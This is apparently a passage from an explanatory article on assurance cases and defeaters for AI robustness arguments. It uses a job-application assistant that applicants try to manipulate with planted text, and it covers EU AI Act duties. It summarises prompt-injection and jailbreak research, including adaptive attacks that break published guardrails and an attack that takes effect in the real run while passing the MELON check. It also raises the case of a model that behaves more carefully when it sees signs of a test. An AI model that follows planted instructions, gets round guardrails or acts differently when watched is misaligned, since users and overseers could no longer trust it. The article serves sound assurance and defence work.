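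The developer could mark D1 as addressed, which would turn it into a comment with no effect on the calculation. It chooses to refute D1 with a second-level defeater, D2: "The tests leave out no kind of manipulation that makes up at least 1% of manipulated applications." The support for D2 is the random sample. The probability that 1,000 random draws would miss a particular kind with a share of 1% is about one in 23,000. If each application contains only one kind, there can be at most 100 kinds that common, so the probability of missing any of them is below 0.5%. The developer marks D2 as an exact defeater. D2 is true, so D1 is false, and R1, C1 and C0 are true again. (A sceptic could still ask whether the employers noticed all the manipulated applications, and attach a further defeater to D2.)

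D2 has to be exact for this to work. An ordinary defeater would only leave D1 unsupported, and an unsupported doubt still blocks C1. Attacking one of the claims in D1's subcase would have the same result. In their introduction, Bloomfield and colleagues imply that any sound second-level defeater refutes the one above it, but their rules give that result only for an exact defeater, which is the kind they use in their own example. The stricter rule is less convenient, but it seems logically right to me, because a critic may have bad reasons for thinking that the tests are unrepresentative and still be correct.

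Some months later a regulator (also imaginary) publishes guidance asking developers to report a separate success rate for each known kind of manipulation. One of the developer's lawyers attaches a defeater, D3, to the reasoning step beneath C2: "The lawyers' opinion relies on a single overall rate, not the separate rates requested in the guidance." C2 becomes unsupported, and so does C0. C1 stays true because nothing about the assistant or its tests has changed. If the lawyers confirm that the guidance applies, D3 becomes true. C2 remains unsupported rather than false, because the guidance is not the Act and a court might accept the overall rate.

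| Step | Defeaters | R1 | C1 | C2 | C0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | True | True | True | True |
| Reviewer raises D1 | D1 unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | True | Unsupported |
| Investigation sustains D1 | D1 true | Unsupported | Unsupported | True | Unsupported |
| Developer repairs and retests | D1 unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | True | Unsupported |
| D2 refutes D1 | D2 true, D1 false | True | True | True | True |
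| Lawyer raises D3 | D3 unsupported, D1 false | True | True | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Lawyers sustain D3 | D3 true, D1 false | True | True | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The developer could have cleared D1 without a new test by accepting it as a residual risk. An accepted defeater counts as false, so C1 and C0 would have become true. Someone who sees only the final statuses cannot tell whether the developer disproved a defeater or accepted it.

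### The same rules as a program

Bloomfield and colleagues also translate their rules into a logic program, which is a list of facts and if-then rules from which software works out what it can prove. They use s(CASP), a system for a kind of logic programming called answer set programming. Slightly simplified, the job-application case looks like this at the point where D3 is a bare doubt:

```
m1.
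d2.
opinion.
good_enough.
r1  :- -d1.
c1  :- m1, r1.
c2  :- opinion, -d3.
c0  :- c1, c2, good_enough.
d1  :- -d2.
-d1 :- d2.
```

The first four lines are facts. The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a minus sign means that the statement is false. The exact defeater D2 needs two rules, one for each direction. From `d2` the program proves `-d1`, then `r1`, then `c1`. It cannot prove `-d3`, so it cannot prove `c2` or `c0`. It cannot prove `-c2` either, so `c2` is unsupported, which means that the program can neither prove nor disprove it.

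Answer set programming also has a weaker negation, `not d3`, which is true whenever the program fails to prove `d3`. If the rule for `c2` used it, D3 would have no effect until somebody confirmed it. Bloomfield and colleagues use the strict minus sign instead, so D3 blocks C2 until somebody disproves it. This choice puts the burden of proof on the developer.

According to the 2024 report, their software, Clarissa/ASCE, did not yet support refutational reasoning, meaning the rules by which a claim or a defeater becomes false. Later product descriptions do not make clear whether it now does. SRI, the research institute where Rushby works, lists logical and probabilistic assessment, defeaters and residual doubts among Clarissa's features, and says that the tool can use a language model to translate claims into logic for s(CASP). Adelard advertises that version 5.1 of ASCE can filter, hide and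 export defeaters and includes GSN's challenge line and cross. It has since added a newer format aligned with Assurance 2.0. A tool could have all these features and still not infer that D2 makes D1 false, so a prospective user should first try a small example such as this one.

### Calculation or judgement

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group thinks experts should judge how far a defeat spreads, rather than leaving it to software. It suggests recording the reasons in the text that accompanies the diagram, and expects that authors will usually restructure the argument anyway. Some GSN software also leaves decisions about defeat to the author. In the open-source tool documented in *Dialectic Extension*, for example, the author marks an element as defeated by typing `defeated: true`.

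In one of the working group's examples, a goal has three supporting goals, and new evidence defeats one of them. The experts judge that the top goal still holds on the strength of the other two, but with weaker support than before. Under the three-valued rules of Bloomfield and colleagues, however, the top goal would be unsupported. The same difference would arise if the developer supported C1 with both a test and an argument that a filter removes all invisible text. A defeater of the test alone would leave C1 unsupported under these rules, even if the filter argument were convincing by itself.

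Bloomfield and colleagues considered letting a claim stand when any one of several arguments for it holds. They rejected this for ordinary cases because an author could finish one argument and leave the others empty, which would undermine the purpose of having several. This concern is reasonable for a case still being written, but less so for a finished one in which two complete arguments support the same claim.

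They express weaker support separately from the three statuses, as a degree of doubt, which is one minus confidence. By default, the doubt about a claim is the sum of the doubts about its subclaims and side-claim. With a 2% doubt about M1 and a 5% doubt about R1, the doubt about C1 would be 7%. Strictly speaking, this applies only to cases with no open defeaters, and they use it to decide where more work is needed, not whether to accept the case.

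Bloomfield and colleagues concede that doubt could reasonably spread downward too. If a reviewer showed that C1 measures the wrong thing, because employers care how far a candidate moves and not how often, the tests beneath C1 would be of little use even if each was sound. The rules would still leave M1 true. Bloomfield and colleagues say that no rule for spreading doubt is beyond dispute, and that theirs are meant to show whether an argument is complete and which parts most need attention.

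GSN and Assurance 2.0 disagree less than they seem to. Bloomfield and colleagues write that GSN has no status between true and refuted, but the GSN working group's own guidance includes a goal that experts still believe after a defeat and describe as "unsupported". Assurance 2.0 also relies on human judgement, because a person decides that a defeater is relevant before the calculation starts. The calculation is useful mainly for keeping track of effects, because in a case with hundreds of claims, people will forget that a change to one test affects a claim several levels up. An "unsupported" status should prompt people who know the system to judge whether the remaining support is good enough to keep it running.

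### Whether resolved defeaters should stay

In eliminative argumentation, the developer cannot delete a doubt after resolving it, because the resolved doubts are the support for the claim. Removing them would leave nothing but the claim and some loose evidence. (Whether a higher count of resolved doubts justifies more confidence is a separate question.)

Bloomfield and colleagues think an ordinary defeater should be active only while people are writing or reviewing the case. The case that evaluators receive should contain no active defeaters except accepted residual risks. They would keep resolved defeaters as commentary that readers can hide, because a later reviewer may have the same doubt. Their colleague Shankar is less keen on keeping them, and maintains that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". On that view, evaluators should judge the finished argument for themselves,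 without being led through its history.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group lets the author choose where to keep resolved challenges. They may stay in the final diagram to strengthen it, or go into a separate module, a hidden layer or an earlier version of the file. The group also allows defeaters that remain in a finished case to represent doubts the developer has accepted.

An old defeater that stays in the argument needs some explanation. Once the developer has repaired the assistant and rerun the test, D1 no longer makes sense to a newcomer, who will find plenty of fake notes in the new tests. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend adding a description of the original problem and how the developer solved it, or rewriting the subcase to explain why the objection fails against the current version.

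There is a strong case for keeping resolved defeaters when the claim is about robustness to attack. Applicants may return to an old trick after an update to the assistant removes the protection against it, and a developer who had deleted D1 would have to rediscover the problem. Shankar's objection is mostly about what evaluators should see first, so a tool that hides the commentary by default largely addresses it.

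### Two cases for language models

In 2024, Momcilovic and colleagues drew two GSN cases for language models, with counter-goals for some ways the argument might fail. One case concerns models that write or translate code. Its top goal, G0, is that the system is robust to adversarial attacks, and G1, below it, extends this to every programming language the system supports. The argument divides the possible weaknesses by programming context and assigns guardrails to them. The evidence includes tests that translated code behaves like the original, and libraries that look for known vulnerabilities such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. One objection, in a node labelled CC1.5.5, is that attackers may switch context or use complicated edge cases that the guardrails do not cover.

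Code has the advantage that developers can measure its test coverage. For translation from Python to C, for example, software tests would measure coverage of the inputs and outputs. As users submit new kinds of code, gaps in that coverage could produce defeaters to goals that used to be valid. The paper explains the counter-goal CG1.5.1 this way. The same information could show that a guardrail is no longer needed.

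In the other case, the top goal, G2, is that the system handles a variety of natural language tasks robustly. One counter-goal, CG2A, is that a model may extract instructions from certain sets of characters and then behave unexpectedly. The guardrails include a filter for perplexity, which estimates how unlikely a text is according to a model, and another filter that rephrases suspicious inputs. The developer sets up the perplexity filter using a first guess about which inputs are dangerous. Counter-goal CG2.2.1 represents the errors and weaknesses of this filter, and a further strategy deals with them as new information comes in.

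Another counter-goal, CG2B, concerns an attack called approximate model inversion, and Momcilovic and colleagues expect this problem to remain. In Assurance 2.0, G2 would stay unsupported until the developer refuted CG2B or accepted it as a residual risk. Momcilovic and colleagues are more tolerant of open objections. They assume that some attacks will succeed, and judge a case by how well the system deals with them. They also suggest that a simple program could evaluate a machine-readable version of the argument. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) has since provided a formal vocabulary for this purpose, based on version 3 of GSN.

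The 2024 paper uses the phrase "technical or legal defeaters" once, in the introduction, to describe what an assurance case ought to represent besides test scores and checklists. It does not define the phrase or give an example of each kind. All the counter-goals that its text explains concern attacks or faulty guardrails. Both top goals are about robustness, and the discussion of the two diagrams mentions no separate claim about compliance, like C2, that a legal defeater could attack.

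A footnote in the paper contains a good candidate for a defeater. A model might keep producing output that could cause serious harm, while a later guardrail stops it every time. Momcilovic and colleagues say it is unclear whether these repeated incidents could count as proof of deficient risk management under the EU AI Act. If a regulator decided that they do, a log showing that the last guardrail had never failed would become a reason to doubt that the developer complies with the law.

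Technical and legal defeaters differ in what they rest on. D1 is technical because it rests on facts about applicants and tests, while D3 is legal because it rests on what a regulator will accept as proof.

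## Which technical findings defeat a robustness argument?

A technical defeater is based on facts about the model, its attackers, its tests or its use. In the job-application case, as it stood after the first test, C1 (the 1% limit on changed rankings) rests on M1 (the record of 1,000 clean tests) and R1 (the side-claim that those tests resemble real manipulation). A new attack, a gap in the evaluation, a change to the model or its guardrails, and a change in use can each damage this argument, but they don't all affect the same part of it.

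### A new attack

Suppose researchers publish a way of planting text that none of the 1,000 tests used. If applicants adopt it, R1 is no longer true, so the finding is a rebutting defeater of R1 and leaves C1 unsupported. It rebuts C1 itself only if the new attack is common and effective enough to push the overall success rate above 1%. If the older manipulations work 0.1% of the time and the new one works 40% of the time, that happens once the new one makes up about 2.3% of manipulated applications.

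The clean test cannot settle the matter. Its 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which 1,000 independent tests would all come out clean only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05 gives the 0.3% mentioned earlier:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

This *p* is the rate for manipulations drawn the same way as the test applications, so the bound does not apply to attacks that sampling method could not have produced.

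If each try has a 0.3% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 1,000 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%. This is consistent with C1, which allows some changed rankings, but it would defeat a claim that nobody can manipulate the assistant. An employer should worry if its careers page lets one applicant score 1,000 versions of a résumé.

A bound on a model's failure rate may not hold against a stronger attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested how well seven language models resist prompt injection, which is text that a third party plants in material a model reads in order to steer it. In each of 100 invented scenarios, an AI attacker tried to make the model take a harmless action that its user had not asked for. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted three of the attackers in all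 100 scenarios, with up to 150 tries per scenario. (Another table in the paper gives 99.1% for one of the three.) No failures in 100 scenarios gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, but only against those three attackers. A stronger attacker, Gemini 4 Argon itself, succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within 320.

Kurakin and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any attempt succeeded. If attempts were independent and each succeeded about 0.13% of the time, 34% of scenarios would be broken within 320 attempts. The real attempts were not independent, because the attackers learned from their failures, but the comparison shows that a model could stay well below a ceiling of 1% per attempt while a persistent attacker still broke a third of scenarios. The team, which works at Google DeepMind, switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini,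 so these figures apply to the model and not the finished product.

### How published defences have fared

Researchers first ran into this problem with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences against such images. Seven of them obstructed the mathematical search that attack programs used, which made them look stronger than they were. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The better of the remaining two defences still classified 47% of the attacked images correctly, and the attacks did not contradict its inventors' claims.

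The usual advice was to test a defence with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that defence, and by 2020 nearly all inventors of defences did so. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, and found that most gave no protection at all. The inventors of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. The inventors had not tried hard enough to break their own defences, since the successful attacks used only well-known tools.

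The same problem recurred with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks (users' attempts to get past a model's safeguards) and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Result of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Success above 95% against each |
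| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed every time; MELON 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knew its design |

Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. A developer who relies on automated attacks alone may therefore miss many attacks that people would find. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the team used different tasks and attacks for different defences.

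A result like this is a rebutting defeater of any claim that repeats the original figure. MetaSecAlign had an attack success rate of 2% against a fixed set of attacks and 96% against adaptive attacks. This would defeat a developer's argument for C1 that cited the 2%, but not one that rested on a fair test of the assistant itself.

Some later results are milder. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest success rate against each of several defences on one small model averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets, made against nine arrangements of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked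 each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. By the calculation above, that puts the rate for similar attacks below 0.02%. The job-application developer can't simply copy this filter, because it checks for a known secret, and a manipulated ranking looks like any other ranking.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that fixed attacks on a defence outside the model succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive attacks 2.6%. This result is encouraging but preliminary, with a sample size of three. An adaptive attacker can always reuse the fixed attacks, so the lower adaptive rate suggests chance or a weak attacker more than a strong defence.

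### What a broken defence is still worth

A developer may reply that a defence can be worth having even if experts can break it, because most attackers are not experts. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, writing that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks, and they did not try to measure how much effort a break requires. Tramèr and colleagues do not claim that the techniques they defeated are worthless. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) goes further and objects to a double standard, in which an attack needs to work only once, under favourable conditions, while a defence is expected to hold for many models and attackers.

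Some models appear to take more effort to attack than others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers therefore needed about 200 attempts per success against Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

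This reply is strong for C1, which concerns the manipulations that applicants actually use. Most applicants who plant text only add lists of skills. An applicant who applies once and never sees a score cannot make 200 attempts, so a published break of the assistant's filter does not by itself show that C1 is false.

However, only one person has to do the work of developing an attack. An expert could develop a passage on a different model and post it online, and applicants would only have to copy it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten only weak models were less useful, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The effort needed can also fall without any change to the defence. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, with 150 tries against Gemini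 4 Argon, a weaker attacker succeeded in no scenarios and a stronger one succeeded in 13.

A developer whose argument relies on attacks being difficult should therefore write that assumption into the claim, for example by limiting C1 to applicants who cannot try out the assistant and have no access to a passage that someone else has tested. Reviewers can then look for defeaters of those two conditions, such as a careers page that shows scores or a passage circulating on a forum.

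### A gap in the evaluation

If an attack was already known when the developer ran the test, the evaluation was at fault and C1 never had proper support, even if the developer had not heard of the attack. R1 is false both in this case and when the attack was invented after the test, but in the latter case the test is still good evidence about the past.

One kind of gap is a test that is too easy. Besides the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure, Bloomfield and Rushby mention an older one by I.J. Good, which grew out of his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. The weight of evidence E for a claim C is:

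log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Here too, zero means the evidence is worthless. Suppose an assistant for which C1 is true passes a test 95% of the time. How strongly a pass supports C1 then depends on how often weak assistants also pass. The table uses base-10 logarithms and starts from even odds that C1 is true.

| Weak assistants that pass | Weight of a pass | Probability of C1 after a pass |
|---|---|---|
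| 1% | 1.98 | 99% |
| 50% | 0.28 | 66% |
| 90% | 0.02 | 51% |

A developer learns almost nothing when its assistant passes a test that 90% of weak assistants also pass. About 84 independent passes on such tests would provide as much evidence as one pass on a test that only 1% of weak assistants pass. The developer can estimate the pass rate for weak assistants by running the test on assistants known to be weak, such as its own with the guardrails removed.

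Fixed collections of attacks often seem to belong in the bottom row. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done well on such collections. Kurakin and colleagues note that recent Gemini models fail on fewer than 1% of the stored attacks from the public competition, yet the best of them failed in 34 of 100 new scenarios. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points out that even attacks withheld from a defence's developers test it only against a declared range of attacks. An adaptive attack is needed to find out whether the defence has merely moved the weakness elsewhere.

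### Faulty items and tests that look like tests

A test can also contain faulty items, and what they defeat depends on the fault. If the scoring program missed a change in the ranking, M1 is false and the defeater is undermining. This is a practical worry because developers often use a model as the grader, and Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool such a grader too.

Even a simple scoring rule can produce errors. Kurakin and colleagues compare text by counting its characters without regard to order, so a booking number with two digits swapped counts as a perfect match, and a failed attack could be scored as a success. This is probably rare, since the model must also choose exactly the right action and get every numerical value right, but someone should still read a sample of the results to check.

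Other faulty items could never have revealed a failure. Suppose that converting some test files to plain text deleted the planted passages before the assistant read them. M1 would still be true, because the rankings did not change, but those items would provide no evidence about manipulation. This defeater undercuts the inference from M1 to C1. The damage depends on the number of faulty items. A test with no failures needs at least 299 valid items to support a 1% ceiling on the failure rate at 95% confidence. The developer's test could therefore contain up to 701 of these faulty items and still support C1, provided the remaining 299 were a fair sample.

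A test may also give a guardrail information that it will not have in use. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a guardrail whose measured benefit was statistically significant in three of four comparisons, or in none, depending only on what text it could read during scoring. The attack, prompts and grader were the same each time, so a stronger attack would not have exposed the problem. In the job-application case, the test files might have had names like "manipulated_017" that the filter could read. That would undercut the inference from the filter's test performance to its performance on real applications.

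The assistant might behave differently when it sees signs of a test. If every test application came from an obviously invented person, a model that handled apparent tests more carefully could pass all 1,000 tests and do worse with real applicants. The test record would still be accurate, so M1 would stand. The defeater would undercut the inference from the assistant's behaviour under test to its behaviour in use, and more tests of the same kind would not repair that inference.

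A related failure has occurred in MELON, a guardrail that runs a model once on the user's request and once on a harmless substitute, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times. Nasr and colleagues' attacks often took effect in the real run but not in the check, so a harmful run can pass the check. This result does not show that the model recognised the check, since it received a different request each time.

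For the assistant, the worry remains a doubt until someone investigates it. The developer could mix test applications, disguised with ordinary names and layouts, in with real ones and remove their results before the employer sees them. If 299 such applications, sampled the way real manipulations occur, all left the ranking unchanged, they would support C1 without relying on the original test.

### A proof that covers the wrong threat

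Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analyse in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It turns an ordinary classifier into a smoothed one as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each.
2. Let the ordinary classifier label every copy.
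3. Return the label that it gives most often.

A small change to the image hardly affects the mixture of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. If the most common label has a probability of at least p_A, every other label has a probability of at most p_B, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change smaller than R can alter the answer:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

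Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixels, whose values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A change of size 0.64 could move one pixel by 64% of the full range, or 100 pixels by 6.4% each.

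The developer has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. They also prove that the guarantee can't extend beyond R without more knowledge of the classifier, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer.

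Suppose the job-application developer uses this method for a filter that labels each scanned page "clean" or "hidden text". For a page labelled "hidden text" with the probabilities above, no change smaller than 0.64 will turn the label into "clean". But an applicant can print an extra line on the page. If that turns 1,000 pixels from white to black, the size of the change is the square root of 1,000, or about 32, roughly fifty times the guaranteed radius.

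The theorem is still true, but the side-claim that applicants' changes stay within 0.64 is false. The larger change is a rebutting defeater of that side-claim, and it also undercuts the step from the theorem to the claim that applicants cannot fool the filter. The proof does not establish whether the extra line fools the filter.

The guarantee can be too narrow to cover even subtle changes. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the guaranteed radius is typically smaller than changes people cannot see. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) mentions an attack by Ghiasi and others on certified defences. If the proofs are sound, the attack must fall outside what they guarantee.

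Widening the radius lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifiers that Cohen and colleagues built gave correct, guaranteed answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 44%.

### A change to the model or its guardrails

When the developer updates the assistant, M1 is still a true record of what the old version did, so the update undercuts the step from M1 to C1. If the case names the tested version as context, the defeater belongs on that context instead.

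Bloomfield and Rushby give no value to a check on a previous version if the requirements have changed since then, even slightly, unless the engineers know more about what changed. The developer can recover some of the check's value by showing what the update did not change.

Robustness can change a great deal between consecutive versions of a model. Kurakin and colleagues found that, when the strongest attacker had 150 tries per scenario, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 3% of scenarios and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 31%. The next version, 3.8, resisted in 34%, but with only 100 scenarios that difference could be chance. No one could have predicted from the version numbers alone which update would matter. A model's settings can also affect its robustness. When Dziemian and colleagues reran stored attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked when the model reasoned before answering and 35% when it did not.

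Adding a guardrail does not guarantee an improvement either. Researchers often combine a new defence with adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak to prepare the classifier for stronger ones. A developer who adds a filter and retrains the model around it should therefore retest the whole assistant, not just the filter.

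The new test can be smaller than the first. To support C1 at 95% confidence, the developer needs 299 clean results from a fair sample of manipulations, or 473 results if one of them shows a changed ranking. Clean results on 100 applications would support a ceiling of only about 3%. Momcilovic and colleagues limit their two cases to models that receive no further training, because they think continuous training would require new evidence about the guardrails. If a model changes every week, even 299 careful tests per version may be a burden for the developer.

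### A change in use

An employer may start using the assistant for a kind of job the tests left out, or let it remember earlier applicants. The test applications then no longer resemble the real ones, even though nobody has changed the model or invented an attack. This change is a rebutting defeater of R1. If the case lists the permitted uses as context, the new use falls outside that context, and the case offers no support for it. Momcilovic and colleagues add that memory and use for several purposes give attackers more to exploit.

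Attack success rates in the competition varied with the task. Dziemian and colleagues report average rates of 4.82% when the model used software tools, 2.51% when it wrote code, and 3.13% when it operated a computer through the screen. The last figure covers only the ten models that could process images. A developer cannot reliably use these averages to adjust a result from one task to another, because individual models can depart from them. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more often when it operated a computer (1.1%) than when it used tools (0.6%), the reverse of the average pattern.

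A model with a low average failure rate can also be much weaker on some tasks than on others. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success, about 7 scenarios would have remained unbroken, but 24 did. Uneven effort by the participants may explain part of the difference, but the failures were probably concentrated in certain tasks. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.2% over all the tested jobs could likewise have a much higher rate for one of them, and C1 would become false if an employer switched to using it mostly for that job.

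Some changes in use leave R1 and C1 intact but defeat the side-claim that a rate of 1% is good enough. If manipulation succeeds in one application in 10,000, as in the earlier estimate, an employer with 1,000 applications a year can expect one changed ranking in ten years, while one with 100,000 can expect ten every year. The side-claim may also fail if an employer starts inviting the top-ranked applicant automatically. Testing the assistant would not reveal this change, because the assistant behaves as before. The developer therefore has to ask employers what they do with the ranking.

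## How can the law defeat the argument when the model has not changed?

Suppose the developer freezes the job-application assistant, including its model, filters and settings, on the day of release. C1, the 1% limit on changed rankings, may stay true for years. C2, the claim that this level of robustness meets Article 15 of the EU AI Act, can still lose its support, because a legal defeater concerns what the law requires, how it is interpreted, whom it binds or what counts as proof of compliance.

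Reading the Act suggests five ways the law can defeat the argument when the model has not changed: a new or altered duty, an authoritative interpretation of an open term, a new category for the system or a new role for a company, a change in what is accepted as proof, and a new jurisdiction. This is a working division, not an established one.

### What the case has to answer to

The Act's detailed requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes employment (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). An assistant that ranks job applicants almost certainly falls under Annex III.

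Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's life, but gives no number. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance, with defences that suit the circumstances and the risks.

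Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 as covering unintended causes and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate ones. The Act calls the first robustness and the second cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers, however, call resistance to deliberate manipulation "adversarial robustness", so most of what C2 means by robustness is cybersecurity in the Act's terms. The Act is not consistent about this. Recital 27 puts resistance to attempts to alter a system's use under "technical robustness". (A recital is an explanatory statement at the front of an EU law and does not strictly bind anyone.)

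C2 could depend on which paragraph of Article 15 applies. If a court decided that an applicant is not an "unauthorised third party" because she is entitled to submit a résumé, her hidden list of skills would fall under paragraph 4, if it fell under Article 15 at all. Paragraph 4's "as resilient as possible" sounds stricter than paragraph 5's "appropriate", and an opinion that dealt only with paragraph 5 would no longer support C2.

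Article 9 requires a risk management system. According to the consolidated Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the developer has to repeat four steps throughout the system's life:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use.
2. Estimate those risks, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any further risks that emerge from data on actual use.
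4. Adopt measures against the risks.

The developer must then judge the residual risk acceptable. (The Act uses "residual risk" in its ordinary sense, not to mean an accepted defeater.) The developer must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined beforehand.

This exposes a gap in the job-application case, because C2 covers only Article 15. If the developer chose the 1% ceiling after seeing the clean test result, C1 and C2 could both be true and the assistant would still fail to meet Article 9. C0, the top claim, is that the assistant's robustness is lawful, so it needs a further legal claim about Article 9. The side-claim that 1% is good enough is also partly legal, because the Act requires the residual risk to be acceptable.

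### Duties on the model itself

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers must document these models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning, roughly, those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Their providers must carry out evaluations that include adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

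A supplier can comply with Article 55 without testing whether a hidden list of skills changes a ranking, so its compliance does not establish C2.

Momcilovic and colleagues start from the premise that the Act "does not regulate the models themselves". This is true of most models, but not of general-purpose models, which Nolte and colleagues describe as the only exception and which include the large language models that the 2024 paper studies. Article 2 of the Act expressly binds providers who place general-purpose models on the EU market. Momcilovic and colleagues partly correct the premise a few lines later, where they say that model developers' duties are largely limited to factsheets and mention extra requirements for systemic risk. *Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning for EUAIA Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024), a companion paper, lists duties to report on adversarial testing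 and to supply information about safeguards at the request of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI.

The premise is harder to defend now than it was in 2024. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

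If it did that to the model underlying the job-application assistant, the developer would have to find another model, even if the assistant itself complied with the law. An assurance case that considers only the system's legal compliance omits the assumption that the supplier may lawfully keep supplying the model.

### A new or altered duty

The best recent example of legal change is the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU published in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It amends the AI Act and two other laws, and its changes affect different premises of the argument.

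| Change | Premise it touches | Effect on a robustness case |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk requirements start later | Articles 9 and 15 bind the developer now | Relieves the case for the time being |
| New bans on certain sexual material | The legal claims cover every duty on the system | Defeats the case of an image generator with weak safeguards |
| Narrower meaning of "safety component" | The system is high-risk | Relieves some makers of products |
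| AI in machinery moves to machinery law | Article 15 is the source of the duty | Defeats that premise, though equivalent duties will follow |
| Original providers must give more help to whoever takes over their role | The new provider can get the information it needs | Supports the new provider's case |
| Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can count towards Article 15 | Only the lawyers' opinion supports C2 | Offers C2 a second source of support |

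A new legal duty usually leaves the existing legal claims true. It defeats the side-claim, often unwritten, that those claims cover everything the law requires. C0 would then lose its support even though C2 still held.

The new bans cover realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. They do not affect the job-application assistant, so this example uses a hypothetical image generator. Its developer claims that at most 1% of attempts to get past the safeguards and obtain such material succeed. Until now, the developer has used that figure for its own policy.

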